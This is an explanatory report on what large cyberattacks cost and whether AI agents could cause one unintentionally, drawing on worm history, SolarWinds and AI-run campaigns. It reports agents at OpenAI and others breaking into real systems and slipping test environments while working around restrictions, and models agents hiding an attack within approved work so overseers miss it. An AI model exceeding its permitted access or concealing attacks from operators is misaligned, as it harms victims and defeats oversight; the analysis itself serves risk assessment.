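# What a large AI-driven cyberattack would cost, and whether one could happen by accident

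## How to count the cost of a cyberattack, and what counts as an accident

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt, damage or steal from computer systems without their owners' permission. For most of computing's history, people did this work themselves, using software they had written for the purpose. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of it. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese attackers had used its model Claude to attack 30 companies and government agencies. According to Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), this was the first known large-scale campaign to run with minimal human involvement. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test without a human telling them to.

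These events raise the worry that people could use AI to attack more cheaply than before, and that AI systems could carry out attacks nobody wanted. Both risks depend on cost. If a large attack takes months of work and millions of dollars, few people can afford one, and it is hard to see how one could happen by mistake. If it takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, more people can afford one, and an accident is easier to imagine.

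### The basic terms

An AI agent is a general-purpose AI model that uses tools in a loop to act on computers. The model receives a task and writes a command, a program runs the command and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. This can go on for hours without human involvement. Each round uses inference compute, which is the computing needed to run a trained model. Training the model is a separate and much larger expense. AI companies usually charge for inference by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, so an agent that works longer costs more.

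Some intrusions need only an exposed password, but many others depend on a flaw in software. An exploit is code or a method that uses such a flaw to do what the software's owner did not allow. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Once they learn of it, they can write a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but users often install patches late. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), stress that finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it require different skills.

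A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself, so its author can release it once and does not have to break into each machine separately.

### How large is large?

Losses to single firms are at the low end of the damage scale. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. Victims also face lost business, legal fees and repairs. A data breach at the credit-reporting firm Equifax led to $221.5 million in short-term costs, $575–700 million in settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. A single victim can therefore lose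 more than a billion dollars, although a theft transfers wealth to the thief, unlike a week of idle factories, which destroys wealth.

The most expensive cyberattacks hit many firms at once. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively, and suspect that no cyberattack has done more economic damage than these two. A $100 billion attack is therefore still hypothetical. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* equates that much damage with a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week.

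California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, sets its threshold at $1 billion of economic harm. OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion of harm. We can use California's threshold to define a large cyberattack as one that causes at least $1 billion of harm.

All of these damage figures are somewhat suspect. Halstead and Righetti found that estimates for one worm, SoBig, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion at a single congressional hearing in 2003. Damage is hard to measure because victims are scattered across countries, indirect losses are difficult to separate from other economic changes, and a sale that one firm loses may go to its rival. An estimate of $10 billion is best read as "probably between $1 billion and $100 billion".

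The damage an attack does is also different from the effort it takes. Halstead and Righetti measure effort with a scale from the research organisation RAND, which sorts operations by the people, time and money behind them. At the lowest level, one person with limited expertise has several days and up to $1,000. At the second, a capable individual has several weeks and up to $10,000. At the third, ten experienced professionals have several months and up to $1 million. At the fourth, a hundred specialists with state support have a year and up to $10 million. At the highest, a thousand experts have years and up to $1 billion.

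An expensive cyberattack doesn't necessarily do much damage. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did relatively limited economic damage, even though the whole operation cost an estimated $1–2 billion. The malware itself accounted for perhaps $3–20 million of that. Other cases are needed to show whether an inexpensive attack can do great damage.

### The cost formula

A simple formula keeps the parts of an attacker's bill apart:

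total cost = F + n(c/p)

F is the fixed cost, which the attacker spends once on flaws, tools and infrastructure before attacking the first target. The number of targets breached is n. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, so the average cost per breach is c/p. For example, if one attempt in ten works, the attacker pays for ten attempts per breach on average.

A recent campaign provides real values for part of this. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* reports that the security researcher Snorre Fagerland watched a hacker set AI agents on more than 1,200 websites from late September 2026. The agents got into more than 100 of them and, by Fagerland's estimate, used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens. So c was about $4, p was about one in twelve, and a success cost about $50. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites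 using AI agents* notes that no bill has confirmed the $5,000 figure. That figure also leaves out F. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source platform, and nobody has priced the hacker's own preparation. The $50 does not measure harm either, since Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took.

AI can affect the formula in two ways. An attacker may use it only before the attack, to find a flaw or build a tool. The finished attack then runs as ordinary software, so only F changes. F can be the cost that stops people from attacking. Halstead and Righetti estimate $100,000 to $10 million for what they call an elite exploit, one that needs no user action, gives high privileges and works on widely used software. Alternatively, AI agents may run during the attack and work out how to get through each target. This changes both p and c, the latter because every attempt now uses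 tokens.

Suppose an attacker without AI has a fixed cost of $20,000, pays $100 per attempt and has a 5% chance of success. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | F | c | p | c/p | Total for 1 breach | Total for 50 breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $20,000 | $100 | 5% | $2,000 | $22,000 | $120,000 |
| AI builds the tool | $5,000 | $100 | 5% | $2,000 | $7,000 | $105,000 |
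| AI runs during the attack | $20,000 | $150 | 15% | $1,000 | $21,000 | $70,000 |

For a single breach, an attacker spends least by using AI to work on the tool. Using AI agents to run the attacks costs the same at 15 breaches and less beyond that, even though each agent's attempt costs 50% more than an attempt without AI. The price per attempt is therefore of little use without the success rate.

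Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to require scarce experts and months of work. Their proposed measures fit the formula fairly well: time to completion affects c, success rate is p, and scalability measures whether c/p holds steady as n grows.

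The success rate p may well change over time. It will fall if the attacker starts with the easiest targets, and early attempts may alert the defenders. It also depends on how a target is built. Garg and Dev, in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, contrast two situations. In one, a single employee's mistake lets the attacker in. If each of 200 employees has a 2% chance of making it (invented numbers), the attacker succeeds about 98% of the time. In the other, several steps must succeed in a row. With five steps, p is about 33% if each step succeeds 80% of the time and 59% if each succeeds 90% of the time, so a modest improvement in an agent's reliability can nearly double its success rate on a long task.

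A target is worth attacking when the attacker expects to gain more than c/p from breaching it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this reasoning to organisations that spend little on security because they assume attackers have too little reason to target them. That assumption may be sound for a small shop when each successful breach costs the attacker $2,000, but it looks much weaker at $50.

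The formula fits worms less well, because infected machines do the spreading and the attacker pays almost nothing for each new victim. Nearly all of the cost is in F. This can be true even of worms that use AI agents, which need inference that somebody has to pay for. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a proof of concept that runs on stolen computing, so the victims pay for the inference and each further infection costs the attacker nothing.

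### Three kinds of unintended attack

An attack is unintended when no responsible person meant to cause the intrusion or the spread of damage. By this definition, the break-ins in Fagerland's account were deliberate, even though the hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and let them work on their own.

Sometimes an AI agent chooses to break into someone else's system because doing so helps with a task its operators want done, such as getting a high score or finishing a piece of research. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's agents were trying to succeed at their assigned tasks and worked around the restrictions on them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

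In other cases, an agent attacks a real system that it or its operators mistook for a test target. People asked the agent to hack something, but not that system. Tom's Guide reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments with a live internet connection. This mistake usually happens in such environments.

A deliberate release can also spread further than intended, with or without AI. The standard example is the NotPetya malware. Its makers aimed it at Ukraine, but it also did severe damage elsewhere.

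Real incidents can be hard to classify. In October 2026 an AI hacking tool that a security researcher was testing took customer data from the American company WorkOS. The researcher called it an accident. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), the company and an outside firm confirmed from technical evidence that the researcher's tool was responsible. But nobody has published how the tool got out of its test environment, so it is unclear whether it broke out to achieve a goal or mistook a real company for part of the test. The technical evidence also doesn't establish what the researcher intended.

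### An argument to test

There is a natural argument that large accidental AI attacks are not much of a worry. The version below is a reconstruction and does not come from any particular author.

1. Large cyberattacks take much time, money and compute.
2. Spending on that scale is deliberate, or else somebody notices it.
3. So a large attack is unlikely to happen by accident.
4. Those who would pay for one deliberately have cheaper means without AI, and the right threats or defences can deter them.

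The rarity of such attacks supports the first step. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that cyber operations have seldom had broad and sustained strategic effects, in part because attackers have struggled to assemble enough experts. That observation is about the past and about human experts. Testing the step requires cases in which both the effort and the damage are known, along with measurements of what AI agents cost on comparable work. A single cheap attack with billion-dollar damage would refute the step as a universal rule, though it might still hold as a tendency. Whether a cost counts as "much" also depends on who is paying, since a million dollars is out of reach for a hobbyist but a small expense for a leading AI company.

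The second step should check the purpose of the spending as well as its size, because a company may knowingly pay for a large test that also causes an intrusion. It should also specify who "notices", since that could be the payer, the AI provider or the victim, and whether they notice in time. Lawfare says Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign only because the attackers used Anthropic's own platform, where its staff watch for abuse. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports on agents that had strayed into live Indian systems. CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, found that the AI developers discovered the access in internal reviews and that none of the affected organisations had detected it. These were small intrusions, and a billion-dollar one might be harder to miss. The useful evidence is the delay between the first unauthorised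 act and the moment someone could have stopped it.

The third step follows only if "large" means the same thing in the first two. Expensive attacks may well attract attention, but that is reassuring about damaging attacks only if they are expensive too. "Unlikely" is also ambiguous, because it could describe one run of an agent or a year of runs. If one run in a hundred thousand went badly wrong (an invented rate), a million runs would produce about ten such events. Interpreting a count of incidents therefore requires knowing the number of runs and having some idea of how often a small accident could grow into a large one.

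The last step makes two claims that need separate evidence, one that attackers have cheaper means without AI and one about deterrence. Showing the first requires comparing F and c/p with and without AI for the same attacker and the same kind of target, since a method that is cheap for a state may be unavailable to a lone criminal. If attackers do have cheaper means, AI accounts for less of the danger, but the danger from older methods is unchanged. Deterrence can work by punishment, which threatens the attacker with a penalty afterwards, or by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed. Denial lowers p, and halving p doubles the cost per success, c/p. Punishment adds a penalty that the formula omits, and its effect depends on whether the attacker expects to be caught.

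## Internet worms from 1988 to 2017: large attacks without AI

The first step of that argument is that large cyberattacks take much time, money and compute. There were reasons to doubt this long before AI agents existed, and most of them come from worms. Between 1988 and 2017, individuals, criminal groups and states released worms that reached from thousands to tens of millions of computers, and several behaved in ways their creators had not planned.

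### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early Internet. *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, by the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. Morris said he wanted to gauge the size of the network. Radware's *Morris Worm* puts the network at 60,000 machines and estimates that the worm disabled about 10% of them. Spafford gives the number affected only as thousands, and says the disruption lasted many days.

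One setting caused the trouble. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there, but one time in seven it installed another copy anyway. A machine that received 70 visits from its neighbours would end up with about ten extra copies, all competing for its processor. Each machine received more visits as the worm spread, so a small test would probably not have revealed that this reinstallation rate was ruinous on thousands of machines.

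We have only Morris's word that he meant to count machines, and he had good reason to claim a harmless aim, since a court later convicted him. But his account fits what happened, because crashing the machines would not have helped him count them. He deliberately wrote the program to enter other people's computers, but he apparently did not intend the outage.

### The worms of 1999 to 2004

Individuals kept releasing worms as the Internet grew. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major ones, drawing on a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. The list includes only worms that hit a significant number of companies and that, according to at least one public source, did more than $800 million in damage. A question mark in the table means that Halstead and Righetti are unsure.

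| Worm | Year | Released by | Systems infected | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | Individual | 100,000 | Accident or broad destruction? |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Individual | 50 million | Broad destruction or showing skill? |
| Klez | 2001 | Individual? | 7 million | Unknown |
| CodeRed | 2001 | Unknown | 360,000 | Targeted or broad destruction? |
| Nimda | 2001 | Unknown | Over 1.3 million | Unknown |
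| SirCam | 2001 | Individual? | 2.3 million | Unknown |
| SoBig | 2003 | Individual? | Over 1 million | Money? |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | Individual? | Over 75,000 | Unknown |
| Swen | 2003 | Unknown | 1.5 million | Unknown |
| Mimail | 2003 | Unknown | 21,000 | Money |
| Yaha | 2003 | Hacker group | Unknown | Targeted destruction |
| MyDoom | 2004 | Individual? | 500,000 | Targeted destruction or money? |
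| Sasser | 2004 | Individual | 500,000 to 1 million | Broad destruction or showing skill? |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | Criminal group | 1 to 50 million | Money |
| Conficker | 2008 | Criminal group | 10 million | Money |
| WannaCry | 2017 | North Korea | 230,000 | Money |
| NotPetya | 2017 | Russia | 670,000 | Targeted destruction |

Individuals probably released eight of the thirteen worms from 1999 to 2004, and they didn't need long to write them. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates by Calleja and colleagues that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks of work, Sasser two person-months and MyDoom eight person-months.

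The damage these worms did is far less certain. Johansmeyer's dataset lists $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, several times the usual estimate for NotPetya. Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer used the highest figure, because he wanted to show that cyber risk is lower than many people argue even if those figures are right. He warns that the original sources contain almost no explanation of their methods. Many of the largest figures came from Mi2g, a security firm that used a proprietary model and, according to its critics, stood to gain from alarming numbers.

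Halstead and Righetti check Mi2g's figures against a survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI. Mi2g's data imply that damage grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, but the survey found 1.6-fold growth. If the dataset's 1999 figure and the survey's growth rate are both right, major attacks in 2003 cost about $4 billion, not $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the pre-2005 figures were ten or more times too high.

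With a threshold of $1 billion, whether the early worms count as large depends on such corrections. SoBig still qualifies easily at a tenth of its listed damage, but not at a hundredth. If the five worms of 2003 in the table accounted for the whole corrected $4 billion, they averaged $800 million each. One source gives a figure of more than $1 billion for Melissa, while the worm's author admitted in a plea agreement to more than $80 million. Only four of the 17 worms, ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya, damaged data on the machines they infected. Most of the others did harm by clogging networks, disabling security software or using infected machines to attack chosen websites. Victims can usually recover from a clogged network faster than from lost files.

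The early worms show that one person could reach millions of machines with a few weeks or months of work, but not that one person could cheaply do a billion dollars of damage.

### Why extra victims cost the attacker nothing

A worm's author pays for little beyond writing it, because infected machines spread it. At an assumed wage of $10,000 a month, ILOVEYOU took about $5,000 of work, or a hundredth of a cent for each of the 50 million machines it infected. The AI-agent campaign that Snorre Fagerland observed in 2026 cost an estimated $50 per breach. At that rate, even WannaCry's 230,000 infections would have cost the attacker $11.5 million.

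Worms also spread very quickly, because each infected machine searches for others to infect. SQL Slammer infected 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours until a researcher stopped it. At that rate, infections would double ten times in twelve hours, an increase of about a thousandfold, although any worm slows down as it runs out of vulnerable machines and defenders disconnect theirs.

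The way a worm spreads affects the risk of an accident. Someone who breaks into targets one at a time has to keep putting in money or attention, and can stop when things go wrong. A worm's author doesn't choose each victim, and their expenses don't rise to warn them as it spreads. Unless they built in a way to stop it, they may be as helpless as everyone else. Because a worm spreads on its own, it is both cheap and hard to control, which is a problem for the idea that a large attack must involve a large, noticeable expense.

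### Why worms became rarer

Only four of the 17 worms appeared after 2004, and criminal groups or states made all four. By then Microsoft and others had made worms much harder to write, partly in response to the earlier ones.

Ten of the thirteen worms from 1999 to 2004 spread wholly or partly by email. In 2003 Microsoft introduced mail filtering that, by 2004, caught more than 90% of unwanted messages, and Google later claimed that its filters caught more than 99.9%. A filter can stop an epidemic without catching every message, as long as each infection leads to fewer than one more on average. Suppose that each infected machine emails 100 others and 2% of the recipients open the attachment (invented numbers). Each infection then leads to two more, and the worm spreads. If a filter removes 90% of the messages, each infection leads to an average of 0.2 more, and the worm soon dies out.

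Patching made the other route, flaws in software, harder to use. Microsoft began to release patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly because of worms. In 2004 it changed the default update settings of Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Known flaws now stayed useful to attackers for less time. To reach millions of machines, a worm's author needed an exploit that required no help from users and that most owners had not yet patched against. Such exploits are scarce and expensive, so F in the cost formula went up. Calleja and colleagues found a similar rise in labour. The average malware in their sample took about one person-month to develop in 2000 and about ten in 2018.

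The decline may be partly an artefact of the dataset. Halstead and Righetti say they found no reason to think that the bias in its damage figures changed over time, but their own criticism of Mi2g is a reason to think it did. If that one firm inflated the estimates of the early 2000s, more worms from those years would pass the $800 million threshold than from later years. This probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because many of the early worms infected more than a million machines, whatever damage they did, and the timing of the new defences fits the decline.

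Targeted attacks also became a more attractive way for criminals to earn money, which may have drawn some away from worms. That explains less well why people who released worms to show off or cause chaos have almost disappeared from the record. Since there are a great many such people, their near-absence suggests that they lost the ability to release worms but still wanted to.

### The leak that made 2017 possible

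The two most recent worms in the table used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed it by 2012 at the latest. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code, and the agency then used the exploit for espionage for at least five years. About 400 million systems were vulnerable.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. WannaCry followed on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June. Both targeted the many machines still without the patch.

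So the attackers got their most expensive input for free. WannaCry shows how much this mattered. Its developers already had most of the worm by February 2017, when security researchers found an early version that could not spread.

Halstead and Righetti consider two explanations for why both states waited for the leak. They may have been unable to develop such an exploit themselves, which seems more plausible for North Korea than for Russia. Or they may have had their own and preferred to save them for spying, because an exploit loses most of its value once a worm has exposed it. EternalBlue was about to lose its value anyway, so they lost little by using it. Under either explanation, exploits of this quality were scarce even for states.

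### WannaCry

WannaCry encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours, then nearly stopped after the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered a web address for a small fee. Each copy of the worm tried to contact that address and left the files alone if it got an answer, so registering the address acted as a kill switch.

The security firm Kryptos Logic claims that this prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. Because that count includes reinfections, the number of machines saved was lower, but the attack could clearly have been many times larger. It is unclear why WannaCry's developers included the check. Hutchins thinks errors in the code suggest that WannaCry was released by accident before it was ready. If he is right, even the start of the attack was partly unintended, although the developers certainly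 meant to release something of the kind.

Nobody has systematically measured the worldwide damage from WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti get an upper bound of $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as one of NotPetya's, about $17,000. WannaCry's infections probably cost less, since it did less damage to each machine. Their second estimate, about $1 billion, extrapolates from losses at the National Health Service in England. They have little confidence in it, with good reason, since published estimates for the health service alone range from £5.9 million to £92 million. The evidence doesn't justify an estimate much more precise than $1–4 billion.

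WannaCry was cheap to make and very destructive, but it earned the attackers almost nothing. Victims paid about $250,000 in ransom, and it is unclear whether North Korea cashed out any of it. Even at the low estimate, the damage was 4,000 times the ransom. By contrast, a targeted theft from Bangladesh's central bank brought North Korea $81 million.

### NotPetya

Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit, began work on NotPetya in December 2016. The worm looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying, so the ransom message was probably a disguise. It entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. A Ukrainian official said about 10% of computers in the country failed on the day of the attack, half of them beyond repair.

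About three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. NotPetya spread from there through the internal networks of multinational companies. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and NotPetya came close to wiping all the company's data worldwide. One backup survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before.

The best estimate of NotPetya's damage comes from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. They found that eight infected companies had reported losses totaling $1.8 billion. They then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no infected supplier, and attributed a further $7.3 billion in losses to the attack. Four-fifths of the $9.1 billion total therefore fell on firms that NotPetya had not infected.

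This figure could be too high, because some sales only moved to rivals or to a later month. It could also be too low, because the study leaves out Ukrainian companies, government agencies and hospitals. Halstead and Righetti made a second estimate from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, or about $560 million. Scaling the cost per infection to incomes elsewhere gave only $2.6 billion. They trust this estimate less than the study's, because the minister's figure is impossible to verify, and settle on about $10 billion.

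All eight companies in the study were outside Ukraine. If we add their losses and their customers' losses to the minister's $560 million, more than 90% of the total fell outside Ukraine, the country Russia was attacking. Dollar losses are a bad measure of who suffered most, though, because Ukrainians were much poorer than the other victims, so each dollar lost hurt them more.

### Accident or accepted risk?

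The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, which counts more than 100 affected countries, mentions two views on whether Russia meant the attack to spread so widely: that the attackers accepted the wider spread as a calculated risk, or that they lost control.

There is decent evidence for the second view. The attackers seem to have tried to contain NotPetya. They chose to break in through a Ukrainian program, and unlike WannaCry, the worm spread only inside networks, not across the Internet from one organisation to another. It also hit many Russian companies, which the Russian government almost certainly did not want. As far as Halstead and Righetti know, Russia has not released such a worm since, perhaps because of the backlash, which included sanctions.

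On the other hand, foreign companies with Ukrainian offices were obvious users of M.E.Doc, and a military hacking unit would know that those offices connect to networks abroad. Experts described NotPetya's code as sophisticated and well tested, so carelessness is a less convincing explanation than for WannaCry. Sandworm also had six weeks to observe how quickly WannaCry spread with the same exploit.

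Halstead and Righetti distinguish what an attacker aims at, what they foresee as a side effect, and what they do not foresee. Sandworm aimed at Ukraine. It probably foresaw some losses among foreign companies and went ahead anyway, but it probably did not foresee billions of dollars of losses abroad or the damage in Russia. Without evidence of what its commanders expected, this remains a guess. But whatever they expected, the attackers did not need the damage outside Ukraine and did nothing extra to cause it.

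### Were these attacks expensive?

WannaCry would have cost roughly $230,000 to $1.3 million to develop, including EternalBlue, which its creators did not pay for. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost between $182,000 and $910,000, depending on whether one analyst or five worked on it. They think the rest of WannaCry took between 3 and 25 person-months, which comes to roughly $45,000 to $380,000 at the same American rate of pay. The other software was free or cost about $1,000. Even the top of the total range is little more than a thousandth of the lowest damage estimate.

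These figures leave out failed attempts to find a suitable flaw and the years spent training a state's hackers. If only one such project in ten succeeds, the cost per success rises to at most $13 million, still far less than a billion dollars. Compute costs were negligible. The claim that large attacks are always expensive was therefore false even before AI agents could hack.

After EternalBlue leaked, anyone could download it, and plenty of individuals would have liked to release a destructive worm. None produced one on the scale of WannaCry before most owners had patched their machines. Someone did write EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked NSA tools, but it carried no destructive code, and its author shut it down within weeks of its release. Even with the exploit publicly available, the remaining work seems to have been too much for most individuals in the few months they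 had. A state team could do that work with many errors and still cause a billion dollars of damage. Halstead and Righetti note that neither attack needed the resources of the top two levels on RAND's scale, although states carried out both.

Morris's outage and much of NotPetya's damage abroad show that an attack can grow far beyond its author's plans at no extra cost. But a person deliberately wrote each of these worms to spread through other people's machines, so they are only weak evidence about whether a large attack could begin without anyone setting out to make one.

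## State espionage with and without AI: SolarWinds and the 2025 Claude Code campaign

The author of a worm pays to build it once, and it then spreads by itself. Spies want particular secrets from particular organisations, so someone has to explore each victim's network, decide what is worth taking and avoid getting caught. This makes c high in the cost formula. AI agents can explore networks and sort through files for the price of their tokens, so they should save attackers the most in espionage. Two state campaigns about five years apart, one carried out by people and the other mostly by an AI model, allow a rough comparison.

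### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. In 2020 hackers hid a back door, a piece of code that gives outsiders secret access, in updates to Orion. Witnesses at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) described the timetable. The hackers did a trial run with harmless code in October 2019. Customers downloaded the updates containing the back door between March and June 2020. The security company FireEye found it that December, while investigating a break-in to its own network. The operation lasted at least 14 months, and nobody reported the back door for about nine of them.

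Up to 18,000 organisations downloaded the compromised SolarWinds update, but the hackers broke further into only about 100 of them. Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021) puts the victims at nine federal agencies and 100 private companies. The hackers were after emails, documents and software code. According to Lawfare, analysts firmly attribute the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

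The SolarWinds back door only gave the hackers a way in, and they chose where to use it. Unlike NotPetya, it did nothing destructive by itself. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that the hackers could have done far more destructive things if they had wanted to.

The back door was a fixed cost that gave the hackers a choice of thousands of victims, and the work inside each victim's network cost extra. They used separate infrastructure for each victim, which made it harder for investigators who had found one break-in to find the others. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought they cared more about staying hidden than about completing the mission. Much of their labour therefore went into staying hidden. It is hard to say whether the damage passed $1 billion, because the owner of a stolen email still has it and the harm depends on what the thief does with the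 copy.

### How many people did it take?

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the committee that the operation took "at least 1,000 very skilled, capable engineers". Microsoft's staff estimated this number from the engineering steps they had seen, since they had no way to count the hackers.

Errata Security (2021), a blog by the developer of the network scanner masscan, puts the number below 100. The argument is that reproducing software takes about ten times as much effort as creating it, because the person copying it has to meet a specification and the original programmer did not. Masscan took its developer about six months, yet code-analysis tools estimate that replacing it would cost several million dollars. Hackers can also use any opening they happen to find, while anyone repeating the attack has to find the same one. This is a good reason to think Microsoft's figure is too high,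 but the factor of ten is one person's rule of thumb, so it doesn't establish that the true number was below 100.

Gruber (2021), a technology writer, doubts the figure because large teams are hard to coordinate. He cites Fred Brooks's maxim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The hackers rewrote only about 4,000 lines of Orion's code, although Gruber accepts that much of their effort probably came after the break-in. He also admits that he knows nothing about the details of the case. Microsoft had an interest in making the attackers look formidable. ProPublica reports that the company insisted from the start that it was blameless.

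If Errata Security is right, the 500 engineers whom Microsoft assigned to investigate the attack outnumbered the attackers by more than five to one.

Even with a correct headcount, we would not know how much work the operation took. A thousand people would put in 40,000 hours if each spent a week on it, or about 2.4 million hours if they worked on it full time for 14 months.

### A model of the workload

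In 2023 a researcher in the ERA Fellowship, a research programme, used SolarWinds to estimate how long AI agents would need for a similar attack. The researcher cut Smith's figure to 200 people, because executives of breached companies had reason to exaggerate, and supposed that each of them worked the equivalent of eight full weeks:

200 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours

The eight weeks are a guess. With 100 people instead of 200, the estimate would be 32,000 hours. The researcher used 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year, as a lower bound for attacks on well-defended targets such as government departments. This figure is based largely on intuition about how long it takes to set up a worldwide network of servers. It is only a rough lower bound, because an exceptionally good team might need less time.

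At the $10,000 monthly wage assumed earlier for the worms, 10,000 hours of work cost about $625,000 and 64,000 hours about $4 million. These amounts match the third and fourth of RAND's five levels. A capable state can easily afford such sums, but very few individuals can.

The model then converts the workload into calendar time:

T = W / (N × V × F′)

W is the workload in hours of skilled human labour, N is the number of agents working at once, and V is their speed relative to a human. F′ is the share of the agents' actions spent on the attack. (The original calls this share F, which already stands for the fixed cost here.) The share is small in the model's examples because they concern AI systems whose operators do not want an attack. Such a system has to spend most of its time on its assigned work, or the operators will notice. All the examples use a workload of 10,000 hours.

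| Example | N | V | F′ | Published T | T from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group of fast agents | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Larger group of slower agents | 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| "Strong superintelligence" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 hours | 0.1 hours |
| System still in training | 10 | 5 | 0.001 | 200,000 hours | 200,000 hours |

The published figure of 100 hours for the small group of fast agents is wrong. Ten agents at ten times human speed do the work of 100 people, but if they spend only 1% of their actions on the attack, they do only one person's work on it. They would need the full 10,000 hours, or about 417 days. The formula gives 100 hours when F′, the share of actions spent on the attack, is 1, so the researcher seems to have left the share out. The mistake matters because an attack is feasible in the model if it takes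 between 1 and 100 days. The corrected time is too long, though the larger group's 83 days is still within the limit.

F′ is the most interesting part of the formula for the question of accidents. If a person orders an attack, the agents can spend all their actions on it, and the larger group would need 20 hours instead of 83 days. In this model, an attack that agents hide among other work therefore takes 100 times as long as the same attack ordered by a person.

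The cost of the hidden attack might go unnoticed. By the time agents at F′ = 0.01 have put 10,000 hours of work into an attack, they have done a million hours of work in total. Their operator pays for all of it and wants 99% of it, so the attack would be 1% of a very large bill that somebody had approved for other reasons. This is a problem for the argument that spending on a large attack is either deliberate or noticed.

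### Which assumptions have held up?

The model assumes agents with roughly a person's abilities, including long-term planning. No such agents existed in 2023, and the agents built since then have more uneven abilities. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, identified thousands of serious zero-days. Very few people could do that. Yet an earlier Claude model made mistakes during the 2025 espionage campaign that a competent hacker would not make.

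The researcher expected agents to work at five times human speed in about a decade. At the peak of the 2025 campaign, Claude often made several requests per second, which no human could match. We can't calculate V directly from the request rate, because a request may achieve nothing, but agents probably reached the expected speed sooner than the researcher predicted.

The assumption about oversight has held up worst. A small F′ makes sense if an attack competes with the agents' assigned work. But in the Hugging Face breach the attack served that work, so the agents had no need to ration their effort, and in the 2025 campaign the people in charge wanted the attack.

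Dividing by N also assumes that twice as many agents finish in half the time. Brooks's maxim is a reason to doubt this for people, and agents that share a task need some coordination too. Some steps can't be sped up at all by adding workers. For example, the SolarWinds hackers had to wait for customers to install an update.

### The Claude Code campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. It judged with high confidence that the group was backed by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, among them large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found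 them and notifying affected organisations.

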